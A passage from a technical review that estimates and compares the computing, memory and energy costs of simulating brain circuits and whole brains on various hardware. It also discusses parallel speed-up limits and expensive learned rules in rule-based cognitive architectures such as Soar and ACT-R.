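| Five compartments | 6 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 | 18-fold |

The amount of computation that biological detail in the neurons adds depends heavily on how the program handles synapses. Making the neurons 150 times more complex raises the total operation count by only 6 percent if the program updates every synapse at each time step, but about 120-fold if it processes synapses only when spikes occur.

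Event-driven simulation also loses its advantage for synapses if spikes are frequent and each event takes a lot of work to process. If handling an event takes as much work as 100 routine updates, the two methods require equal work at 100 spikes per second. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate with an event-driven method at any firing rate, because their voltage changes continuously and no simple formula gives its value at a later time. Gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically, cause a similar problem because the neurons influence each other even between spikes.

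### Estimates for whole brains

Zanichelli and colleagues apply this kind of counting to whole brains in two scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses, and the other uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses, which they call moderately complex. For time-stepped simulation, they conclude that a single modern graphics processor (GPU) could simulate a worm or fly brain, a mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain would need a cluster close to the largest in existence in 2025.

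*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory for the mouse, and about 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes for the human. Multiplying the number of synapses by 10,000 steps per second gives similar results, shown in the last column below. The range for human synapses comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

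| Brain | Neurons | Synapses | Synapse updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 6,200 | 6 × 10^7 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 5 × 10^11 |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^14–10^15 | 10^18–10^19 |

In their mouse estimate, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that processing synapses only when spikes occur would reduce the requirements by several orders of magnitude, even if the five-compartment neurons were still updated at every time step. A few operations per synapse update are enough to account for this estimate. The 100,000-neuron example gave only an 18-fold saving with those neurons, but it counted each synapse update as one operation. If an update takes 30 operations, the saving is nearly 500-fold.

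Both scenarios leave out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave), glial cells (non-neuronal brain cells that may affect signalling) and long-term plasticity, so the simulated brains could not form new memories. The estimates also exclude the possibly considerable computation needed to fit a model to experimental data. They count only arithmetic, so a real machine will be slower if it has to wait for data to move between chips.

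The 2008 roadmap covered a much wider range of detail for the human brain.

| Level of detail | Quantities in the model | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^18 |
| Compartments with channels | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 |
| Proteins and metabolites | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10^21 quantities | 10^30 |

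Zanichelli and colleagues cite the range from 10^15 to 10^30 as a sign of how uncertain the requirements are. The roadmap also has a row for single molecules, at 10^43. El Capitan, a supercomputer that performs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second, is more than a thousand times faster than the low estimate of 10^15, but reaching 10^30 would take nearly 600 billion such machines.

Much of the increase comes from the number of compartments per neuron. The row for compartments assumes 10,000, about one per synapse, whereas the moderately complex scenario of 2025 has five. Both are multi-compartment models with ion channels, and a designer could describe either as biologically detailed.

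### Matching what a brain can do

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how many operations per second would be enough for a system to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, whether or not it works like a brain internally. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10 percent.

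The estimate Carlsmith relies on most starts from the brain's signalling. According to his summary for Open Philanthropy, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second produce 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 operations per event, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He allows each neuron another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per second to determine when it spikes, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons. One million operations per second is roughly enough to simulate a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

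Carlsmith's range is lower than the 2025 estimate of 10^19 partly because he counts synaptic events rather than time steps. He acknowledges that counting time steps or using very complex models of what a single neuron computes would give higher numbers. Redundancy among neurons could give lower numbers, since a program might do the same job without modelling each neuron. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

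Carlsmith compares the project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build a new one. The count gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need far fewer. A cognitive architecture that only has to perform tasks can use such a design. If it must also reproduce the brain's own dynamics, the 2008 range is more relevant, and 10^15 operations per second could be far too few.

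### Why the necessary detail is so uncertain

Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* identifies the detail per neuron as the main source of complexity. The number of neurons in a human brain is known quite well, and disagreement about the number of synapses changes the total operation count by perhaps a factor of ten. What is modeled inside each neuron can change the count by many orders of magnitude.

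Modellers have biological reasons to add detail at almost every level. Some synapses change according to the order of spikes only a few milliseconds apart, so a model that learns this way needs fairly precise timing. Dendrites can combine inputs in ways that a point neuron can't reproduce. Chemical processes inside cells affect learning on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks. However, a process may not affect the behaviour a modeller cares about, or a simpler equation may capture its effect. For example, the Izhikevich model reproduces many firing patterns without representing any of the ion channels that cause them.

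Adding detail doesn't guarantee a more faithful model. Schons notes that a single detailed neuron can easily have 50,000 free parameters, often more than the data can determine. Different sets of values may then fit the same recordings equally well but behave differently in new situations. A model with thousands of compartments could therefore take more computation than a well-fitted point neuron and still be less accurate.

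The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap suggests building the most detailed model possible and then simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can collect data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same animal. Such a test would show which details matter in a small brain, but Schons cautions that generalising from these animals to larger brains is speculative.

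## Measured speed and energy of simulated brain circuits

An operation count covers only arithmetic, but a machine also has to fetch data, send messages and wait. To find out how much time and electricity this adds, researchers measure both while running networks of simulated neurons.

### Real-time factor and energy per synaptic event

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, compare simulations using two measures. The first is

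real-time factor = T_wall / T_model

where T_wall is how long the computer takes and T_model is the span of brain time it simulates. If one second of brain time takes 20 seconds to compute, the real-time factor is 20. If it takes a twentieth of a second, the factor is 0.05.

The other measure is

energy per synaptic event = (average power × T_wall) / number of synaptic events

The power should include everything the machine and its network equipment draw from the wall socket. The number of synaptic events is the number of spikes multiplied by the average number of outgoing connections per neuron. Both measures leave out the time and energy needed to build the network before the simulation starts, which can be substantial.

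### The cortical microcircuit benchmark

In 2014, Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, arranged in four layers with an excitatory and an inhibitory population in each. Earlier models had fewer synapses per neuron than real cortex, with uncertain effects on their activity. The new model had a realistic number, but simulating one second of activity took several minutes at first. Groups working on simulation software and neuromorphic hardware began competing to run the model faster, and it became their standard benchmark.

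A simulation's speed and energy use only count if its results are accurate, because cruder calculations take less computing. The circuit's activity is so irregular that researchers compare statistics instead of individual spikes. They check how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how strongly the firing of different neurons is correlated. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of brain time for this check and at least 10 seconds for measuring performance.

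A program can pass the accuracy test without storing 300 million separate weights, because the correlations stay the same if all the synapses between two populations have the same weight. One group's program saved memory by regenerating the connections from random seeds whenever it needed them. This works for a fixed network, but a network that learns has to store each synapse's learned weight.

In ten seconds of brain time, the model produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, or 0.96 billion events per second. Multiplying this event rate by the energy per event gives the joules needed for one simulated second, and dividing that by the real-time factor gives the average power. The table shows these calculations for results collected by Senk and colleagues.

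| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Microjoules per event | Joules per simulated second | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 Intel servers | 2.465 | 9.941 | 9,500 | 3,900 |
| 2018 | 3 Intel servers | 4.584 | 5.816 | 5,600 | 1,200 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 | 4,200 | 210 |
| 2018 | 1 graphics chip (V100) | 1.838 | 0.47 | 450 | 250 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.601 | 580 | 580 |
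| 2021 | 1 graphics chip (RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.055 | 0.25 | 240 | 230 |
| 2022 | 345 programmable chips (IBM) | 0.25 | 0.284 | 270 | 1,100 |
| 2022 | 2 AMD servers | 0.53 | 0.48 | 460 | 870 |
| 2022 | 1 AMD server | 0.67 | 0.33 | 320 | 470 |
| 2023 | 1 graphics chip (RTX 4090) | 0.272 | 0.074 | 71 | 260 |
| 2023 | 35 programmable chips (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 46 | 920 |

The energy needed to simulate one second of activity in essentially the same model fell about 200-fold in five years, mostly because the simulations finished sooner. The 2023 graphics chip drew about as much power as the 2018 one but was almost seven times as fast. The neuroAIx system drew more power than either chip but used the least energy, because it needed only 50 milliseconds per simulated second.

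Smaller transistors account for only part of the improvement. The neuroAIx chips ran the circuit 49 times as fast as the Intel servers of 2018, even though their 28-nanometre manufacturing process was coarser than the servers' 22-nanometre process. They are field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and the designers configured them specifically for spiking networks.

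The speed of SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester, depends heavily on how the network is fitted to it. Its designers intended it to run in real time with steps of one millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate, and in 2018 SpiNNaker simulated it 20 times slower than real time. A year later it ran the circuit in real time, after the Manchester group spread the processing of spikes over more cores, improved the synchronisation and changed the starting voltages so that fewer neurons fired in the first step. The group also used twice as many boards, but the chips were the same, so most of the 20-fold gain came from better software and the new starting voltages.

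The energy figures are less precise than they look. A worst-case estimate from manufacturers' data sheets for the IBM machine was 0.783 microjoules per event, but Senk and colleagues obtained 0.284 when they determined its consumption during simulations. Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous benchmarking*, report that researchers sometimes got significantly different results from supposedly identical benchmark specifications, and that finding the tiny discrepancies responsible could take months. Such problems could explain a 20 percent difference, but not a 200-fold one.

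### More processors for the same circuit

Some groups ran the same circuit on different amounts of the same hardware, which isolates the effect of parallel execution. Two of the comparisons below come from *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026), which used a half-size version of the microcircuit.

| Circuit | Hardware | Real-time factor | Speed gain | Extra energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
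| Full | 3 → 12 Intel servers | 4.584 → 2.465 | 1.86 | 71% |
| Full | 1 → 2 AMD servers | 0.67 → 0.53 | 1.26 | 45% |
| Half | 1 → 2 supercomputer nodes | 0.43 → 0.36 | 1.19 | 56% |
| Half | 1 → 2 programmable chips | 0.73 → 0.51 | 1.43 | 71% |

Every simulation ran faster on more hardware, but the speedup was always much smaller than the increase in hardware, so the energy per event rose. Processors also draw power while they wait, so the rise of 45 to 71 percent doesn't mean that the total work grew by the same amount. Al Hafiz and Podobas attribute the poor gains in their own tests to communication and synchronisation between chips or nodes.

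Adding parallelism within the same chips reduced energy per event instead. When Al Hafiz and Podobas ran the full circuit on two chips and increased the number of cores from 10 to 20, the real-time factor fell from 1.11 to 0.83. Power rose from around 70 to 83 watts, but energy per event fell from 82 to 73 nanojoules. In these tests, parallel execution used more energy when it required sending more data between separate chips or servers.

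### The memory wall

Simulating the microcircuit takes little arithmetic. With 10,000 steps per simulated second and four operations per neuron per step, the neurons require about 3.1 billion operations per simulated second. Adding one operation for each synaptic event brings the total to about 4 billion. A server that performs a trillion operations per second could do that in 4 milliseconds, but the single AMD server of 2022 took 670 milliseconds. Real code needs more than four operations per neuron per step, but probably not 100 times more.

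Moving data takes up much of the remaining time. Al Hafiz and Podobas store each synapse as an eight-byte entry with its weight, destination and delay. At that size, 300 million synapses take up 2.4 gigabytes, too much for the small, fast memory on most processor chips. Whenever a neuron spikes, the program fetches that neuron's list of about 3,900 synapses from a slower memory and adds each weight to a different neuron's input. Simulating one second requires reading at least 7.7 gigabytes this way, and the processor may do only one addition per entry.

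For decades, the speed of arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth, the amount of data that memory and the links between processors can transfer per second. Engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power.

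Latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives, is a separate problem. In an average step of 0.1 milliseconds, the microcircuit produces only 25 spikes, but they lead to about 96,000 synaptic events. The processors need to exchange these spikes promptly because they may affect what happens next. To run 100 times faster than real time, a machine must finish each step in one microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that an older type of link between servers takes five microseconds to deliver a message, while a modern one takes half a microsecond. Graphics chips add a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds whenever a program launches a batch of work. One leading program launches four batches per step, so these delays alone keep its real-time factor at about 0.1 or above.

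Larger networks need more communication between machines. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies sending spikes between computers as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, on both GPUs and CPUs. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes this traffic as huge numbers of tiny messages broadcast irregularly, which standard hardware and software handle badly.

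Synchronisation adds further delays. *OACM* (2026) presents a way of sending spikes without the usual handshake between sender and receiver, which made a simulation of a marmoset brain on up to 174 computers as much as 1.4 times faster. This is a useful gain from changing only the communication method, but it suggests that handshakes account for a fairly small part of the running time.

Special-purpose hardware can reduce several of these delays at once. The neuroAIx system fetches synapse data before it needs them, reads memory without going through a processor, and has extra links between distant chips so that spikes pass through fewer chips on the way. It completes a step in five microseconds, less time than ordinary server software takes just to communicate between machines.

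### Human-scale and mouse-cortex simulations

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, each modeled simply. A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex modeled far fewer neurons in much more detail.

| | Human-scale model | Mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion |
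| Detail | One compartment per neuron | Hundreds of compartments per neuron |
| Hardware | 14,012 graphics chips | Fugaku supercomputer, 158,976 nodes |
| Neurons per chip or node | 6.1 million | About 57 |
| Real-time factor | 65 to 118.8 | At most 32 |

The human-scale model took 65 seconds to simulate one second when its neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. The number of spikes more than quadrupled, but the time less than doubled, so much of the time must be spent on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

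Arithmetic can account for very little of the running time. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) estimates that Lu and colleagues used roughly a tenth of the capacity of an exascale machine, or 10^17 operations per second. With one-millisecond steps and four operations per neuron in each step, the neurons need 3.4 × 10^14 operations per simulated second. The synaptic events need about the same number at the lower firing rate. The model also has four types of synapse and random background input, but even a hundred times as much arithmetic would take the machine less than a second for each simulated second. Lu and colleagues identify spike communication and memory access as the main uses of time.

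Putting neurons that communicate heavily on the same chip cut the largest flow of data between chips by up to half. The chips are also divided into groups. Each chip sends spikes directly to others in its group and through a bridge chip to the rest. This reduces the number of separate messages to roughly its square root, so a chip that would otherwise send messages to all 14,011 others sends about 118. All the computers still have to finish each step before any can start the next, so the slowest one limits the speed of the simulation.

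Wang and Aimone estimate that the model has only about a tenth of the brain's synapses. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times the hardware, or about 126,000 of the same chips. *CerebroSim* describes a newer whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, twice as many as Lu and colleagues had. The paper gives traffic statistics for 18,432 computers running 16 processes each.

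The mouse simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. It covers 86 connected brain regions and calculates voltages along the branches of each neuron, according to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data. According to the project page for Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, the model neurons are "perisomatic", which usually means they have active ion channels only around the cell body. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the news site GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, so running only 32 times slower is impressive. But each neuron had roughly 20,000 times as much computing capacity available per simulated second as a neuron in the human-scale model.

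Arkhipov also said that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. He cautioned that running the model wouldn't make it complete or accurate, and that making it biologically realistic would require much more experimental data.

### Neuromorphic results from 2024 to 2026

Recent neuromorphic systems have lowered the energy further. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran the full microcircuit on two programmable chips with a real-time factor of 0.83, using 73 nanojoules per event. They cite a 2024 design that reached 0.79 on a single chip, using 21 nanojoules per event. The single-chip design uses about 20 joules per simulated second, less than half as much as neuroAIx, but neuroAIx is 16 times as fast.

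BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, has the hardware that most closely resembles neurons. Each neuron is an analogue electronic circuit whose voltage changes continuously, so the system doesn't have to calculate it step by step. In 2025, a group ran a reduced version of the microcircuit on it 10,000 times faster than real time, using less than 12 nanojoules per event. The full circuit doesn't fit because the silicon wafer has only 43 million synapses. The group also had to replace the original synapse model with one the hardware could implement.

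Even at 12 nanojoules per event, BrainScaleS uses at least about 16,000 times as much energy as real brains, for which Senk and colleagues give 19 to 760 femtojoules per event.

Intel's Loihi 2 chip has 128 digital cores, each with its own memory. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) reports using the chip to simulate all 302 neurons of a small worm for 0.3 seconds of simulated time. Loihi 2 took 0.0258 seconds and used 0.013 joules. A standard simulation program on a low-power Nvidia board took 31.19 seconds and used 28.5 joules, about 1,200 times as much time and 2,200 times as much energy.

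The huge ratio is due as much to the comparison system as to Loihi 2. The Nvidia board took 12.5 seconds to simulate two unconnected neurons, or 0.8 milliseconds per step, though each step needs only a handful of operations. Almost all of that time must be overhead, which a faster program could presumably reduce. The network also had very little activity, with only two neurons spiking, both driven directly by the input. Spike times were fairly similar on the two systems, but voltages were less so, with a correlation of 0.43 for the full network.

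Loihi 2 took only 6 percent longer to run the full 302-neuron network than a two-neuron one. The full network has 17 times as many neurons as an 18-neuron version but used 121 times as much memory, which Rosen and colleagues attribute to the connections between neurons. They also mention a 2025 simulation of a whole fruit fly brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips.

Low power doesn't guarantee low energy use, because a slow device draws that power for longer. Niedermeier and Krichmar (2026), in *Full Feature Spiking Neural Network Simulation on Micro-Controllers*, ran 1,200 Izhikevich neurons, with an average of 68 connections each, on a microcontroller, a type of chip found in television remote controls. The whole device drew only about 80 milliwatts but took 27 seconds to simulate one second. It used roughly 1.2 microjoules per synaptic event, more than twice what the AMD servers used for the microcircuit.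 They warn that a valid comparison requires the same network size, neuron model, precision and numerical method, so the comparison with the servers is only a rough guide.

### Learning and cognition

Most of these simulations have fixed connections. The human-scale model and the mouse cortex both leave out learning, and neuroAIx doesn't support it yet. Learning adds calculations and requires the program to write each changed weight back to memory. Senk and colleagues expect it to slow even the microcircuit below its published speeds, and say that current simulators can't be used to study learning in larger models. Wang and Aimone suggest that learning and detailed dendrites could eventually make simulating neurons require more computing resources than the communication between them.

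Learning also takes a long time in the brain. At its published speed, the human-scale model would need at least 65 days to simulate one day of learning, even if learning required no extra computation. At a real-time factor of 0.05, simulating one day would take 72 minutes.

None of these circuits is a cognitive architecture. The microcircuit receives constant or random background input and performs no task. Lu and colleagues used their model to predict how pleasant a volunteer would find 30 pictures, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings. But they derived the model's visual input from scans of his brain, and they used a separate statistical model, trained on his real brain activity, to convert the simulated activity into ratings. Al Hafiz and Podobas solved three easy Sudoku puzzles with a network of 3,645 spiking neurons wired specifically for Sudoku.

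The measurements indicate roughly how fast an architecture made from such circuits could run. A 50-millisecond cognitive cycle would take at least 3.25 seconds at the speed of the human-scale model and up to 1.6 seconds at the speed of the mouse cortex model. neuroAIx simulates 50 milliseconds of the microcircuit's activity in 2.5 milliseconds, but the microcircuit has less than a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

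## Parallel speed-up experiments with rule-based architectures

Soar and ACT-R don't simulate neurons, but they must still compare their production rules with the current situation in every cycle. A program can check each rule independently of the others, so this matching looks ideal for parallel hardware. In the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested how much parallel hardware could speed it up.

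### One cycle of Soar and one of ACT-R

Suppose a kitchen robot has the goal of clearing up. A cup and a plate are on the table, a bowl is on the shelf, and only the table is within reach. The cup is clean, but the plate and the bowl are dirty.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) divides Soar's cycle into five phases. In the input phase, perception writes facts about a cup and a plate into working memory. In the elaboration phase, all the rules that match fire in parallel. One rule proposes putting the cup away and another proposes washing the plate. Soar programmers call these candidate actions operators. The proposals trigger more rules, one of which ranks washing the plate above putting the cup away. When no more rules fire, the decision phase begins, and a fixed procedure compares the rankings and selects one operator. In the application phase, more rules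 carry out that operator by writing a command for the arm, and the output phase sends the command.

If the rankings don't determine which action to take, Soar creates a substate, a separate part of working memory where it can work on the decision. There it might simulate the result of each action, using the same kind of cycle. A hard decision therefore takes more cycles rather than a longer cycle.

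ACT-R restricts working memory to a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small group of facts. The robot's visual buffer might hold the plate, its position and the fact that it is dirty. A rule for washing dirty items and a rule for moving any item both match, but ACT-R selects only one, based on how well it matches and on its utility, a learned estimate of how useful the rule is. The cup isn't in any buffer, so ACT-R can't act on it until a later cycle brings it into view. As Laird points out, the small working memory also forces ACT-R to repeatedly store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them. ACT-R has less to match in each cycle than Soar but may need more cycles.

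In both architectures, one such cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Soar usually runs on a serial computer, which processes the nominally simultaneous rules one at a time and can still finish hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person would.

Sigma, a newer architecture, replaces rule matching with a factor graph, a network that links variables to the functions that constrain them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) lists Sigma's main mechanisms as the factor graph, message passing, and decision control. Messages can in principle travel along many links at once, much as Soar's rules can fire together.

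### How Rete matches rules

Soar matches its rules with an algorithm called Rete, the Latin word for "network". Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, explains it in detail. The kitchen robot's two proposal rules are enough to show how it works:

- Put away: an item is on a surface, the surface is within reach, and the item is clean.
- Wash: an item is on a surface, the surface is within reach, and the item is dirty.

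Rete first sorts the facts into memories, one for each different condition.

| Condition | Facts in its memory |
|---|---|
| Item on surface | cup on table, plate on table, bowl on shelf |
| Surface within reach | table |
| Item clean | cup |
| Item dirty | plate, bowl |

It then joins the first two memories by finding pairs of facts that involve the same surface. This produces two partial matches, called tokens, one for the cup and one for the plate, which Rete stores. Both rules start with the same two conditions, so they share this step. Finally, Rete compares the tokens with the clean items, completing the first rule for the cup, and with the dirty items, completing the second rule for the plate.

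Now the robot moves and the shelf comes within reach. Rete compares this new fact with the three "item on surface" facts and finds the bowl. It then compares the resulting token with one clean item and two dirty ones, and the washing rule now matches the bowl as well. The update takes six comparisons. Matching everything again would take 15, or 21 if the rules didn't share their first step.

The amount of computation needed to add a fact depends on how many other facts it might combine with. If there were another 1,000 items on various surfaces, the program would have to make 1,003 comparisons for the fact about the shelf in the first step alone. Programmers can reduce the number of comparisons with hash tables, which group facts by their values so that the program checks only facts that are likely to match.

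An added rule can require computation even if it never fires. Suppose a third rule has the same first two conditions and requires the item to be broken. Whenever Rete creates a new token, it must also check the memory of broken items, which may be empty. With a thousand such rules, every new token leads to a thousand useless checks.

### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

By 1986, Anoop Gupta and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had concluded that parallel matching made rule-based programs only about ten times faster. Some researchers in the early 1980s had expected a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, because each rule in a thousand-rule program could have its own processor.

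One reason was that each change to working memory affects few rules, and Rete already skips the others. The affected rules also need very different amounts of computation. Suppose a change affects 30 rules, of which 29 take 10 steps each and one takes 100. The total is 390 steps, but 30 processors would still need at least 100, so the speed-up is at most 3.9, even if every rule in the program has its own processor.

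Splitting the matching of a single rule among several processors can speed it up. Gupta, Tambe and colleagues (1988), in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, tried this on a 16-processor machine with shared memory. OPS5 is a rule language in which one rule fires per cycle. One process selected and fired the rules, while up to 13 others took small matching tasks from a queue. They tested three programs, first with a single queue and then with a separate queue for each process.

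| Program | Rules | Speed-up, one queue | Speed-up, many queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik (solves a Rubik's cube) | 70 | 6.3 | 11.4 |
| Weaver (lays out chip wiring) | 637 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Tourney (schedules a tournament) | 17 | about 2.4 | 2.4 |

The single queue was a serious bottleneck because an average task in Weaver took only about 115 instructions, and the processes spent much of their time waiting for access. Tourney was slowed instead by many tasks needing the same part of a hash table. With 11 processes, each one checked the lock an average of 377 times before acquiring it. More elaborate locks raised Tourney's speed-up only to 2.7, but rewriting two of its 17 rules raised it to 5.1.

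The best result was a 12.4-fold speed-up with 13 processes, on the most favourable of the three programs. The other two had speed-ups of 8.2 and 2.7, making the average about 8, so the best result doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of about tenfold. The 12.4-fold speed-up applies only to matching, which took about 90 percent of the running time. If the other 10 percent ran serially without overlapping, the overall speed-up would be 5.8 by Amdahl's law.

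Gupta and colleagues measured speed-ups against the parallel program running on one processor, so the figures exclude the overhead of locks and queues that a serial program doesn't need. The elaborate locks made Rubik slower overall. The simple locks gave a speed-up of 11.4, so the figure of 12.4 probably comes from runs with the elaborate ones. The highest speed-up may therefore not come from the fastest program.

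Their serial program was already 12 to 25 times faster than the standard Lisp version. Rewriting the program had therefore sped it up at least as much as using 13 processors did. Comparing the parallel program with the Lisp version would have made the gain from parallelism look more than ten times larger.

### Why the speed-up stayed low

In Weaver, cycles with fewer than 250 tasks ran 2 to 7 times faster on 11 processes, and longer cycles ran 6 to 10 times faster. One short cycle had about 100 tasks, but on average only 6.5 were available at once. In a longer cycle, dozens of tasks were available at the peak, but the last quarter of the time was spent on a few chains in which each task had to wait for the previous one. More processors would shorten the peak but not the time spent on these chains.

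Gupta and Tambe report in *Suitability of Message Passing Computers for Implementing Production Systems* that on the first message-passing machines, which had no shared memory, a message took about 2 milliseconds to arrive and another 0.3 milliseconds to handle. A processor that performs four million instructions per second finishes a 100-instruction task in 25 microseconds, so sending the task to another processor took far longer than executing it. Gupta and Tambe estimated that newer designs could deliver a token in 3.8 microseconds, which would make distributing such small tasks worthwhile.

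Wu, Miranker and Browne (1994), in *Toward Semantic-Based Exploration of Parallelism in Production Systems*, report that after more than a decade of research, real systems still achieved only about a tenfold speed-up, regardless of the number of processors. They mainly blame the failure to exploit the parallelism in the applications and in the structure of the programs. Early systems ran only the matching in parallel and fired one rule at a time, which limited their speed-up because a single rule changes only a few facts and so leaves little to match in the next cycle.

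Other systems fired several rules at once, but they also gained little speed. Two rules can interfere if they change the same object, or if firing one stops the other from applying. Checking for this while the program runs, and synchronising the rules, can take more time than firing them together saves. Wu and colleagues propose using the programmer's knowledge instead. For example, a rule might raise the pay of every underpaid member of a team. If the programmer knows that nobody belongs to two teams, the program can safely apply the rule to all the teams at once.

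This seems a good solution when the data divide neatly, but most of a single robot's decisions don't. For example, it can't wash a plate and put away a cup with the same hand at the same time. Acharya (1994), in *Scaling up production systems*, puts the parallelism in conventional rule-based programs at no more than about 30- to 40-fold and attributes this limit to the sequential languages they are written in. He reports that the parallelism in many programs written in explicitly parallel languages grows with the amount of data, but those results came from simulations.

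Soar is between these extremes because many rules can fire together before and after the single selection. Gupta and colleagues expected it to offer more parallelism than OPS5, partly for this reason, and reported good speed-ups in early tests of its matching.

### Expensive chunks

Whenever Soar solves a problem in a substate, it can learn a new rule, called a chunk, that produces the result directly the next time a similar problem comes up. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) found that some chunks made Soar slower, although chunks should save time.

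In one of their tasks, Soar has to get from one point on a grid to another, four steps away. Each point has four neighbours. Solving the problem step by step takes four tokens per step, or 16 in total, because heuristics or outside guidance tell Soar which way to go. The resulting chunk covers any two points joined by a path of four steps. But the matcher has no such guidance, so it follows every path:

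4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 tokens

If each condition matches B facts for every token so far, a chunk with D conditions needs at least B^D tokens. A ten-step path on the grid needs about 1.4 million tokens in total. Tambe and colleagues rejected massive parallelism as a solution because each further step multiplies that total by four. Better matching algorithms can also help, but not enough, because matching such rules is NP-hard.

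Expensive chunks can greatly slow a whole task. In a magic-square puzzle, learning reduced the number of actions 6.6-fold but made matching take 25 times as long per action, so total matching time rose fourfold. However, Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks in only four of the several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar.

Their solution was to allow each attribute only one value. The programmer records one point above a given point, one below, one to the left and one to the right, instead of recording that it is "connected to" four others. Each condition then has at most one match, so the number of tokens grows only in proportion to the number of conditions. For example, the chunk for a path of "up, right, up, right" needs four tokens.

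That chunk is also much less general, so Soar needs 25 chunks to reach every point the original covered. But together these need only 100 tokens, compared with 340 for the original. The saving is possible because the 256 four-step paths end at only 25 different points. For paths of ten steps, the restricted system needs 121 chunks and 1,210 tokens instead of one chunk and 1.4 million tokens.

The restriction worked well in practice. The table gives the total running times that Tambe and colleagues measured, to the nearest tenth of a second, with the number of chunks learned in brackets.

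| Task | Several values: before → after learning | One value: before → after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 → 34.6 (11) | 26.7 → 8.9 (86) |
| Grid | 23.4 → 12.7 (17) | 19.8 → 3.1 (142) |
| Magic square | 13.9 → 18.7 (5) | 12.6 → 2.7 (5) |

Acharya objects that in some other cases the number of rules needed to replace a general one grows exponentially, and that the restriction makes programming much harder. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* has a less strict goal, that using a learned rule should never take more computation than the problem solving that produced it. Meeting this goal would exclude the grid's 340-token chunk without restricting every rule in the system.

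ACT-R largely avoids the problem because each buffer holds only one group of facts. A condition that refers to a buffer has only one candidate to match, which limits how much the tokens can multiply.

### Tests with 10,000 and 100,000 rules

Even if each rule takes little computation to match, a system that keeps learning may accumulate too many rules. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested this with a Soar program that worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 problems.

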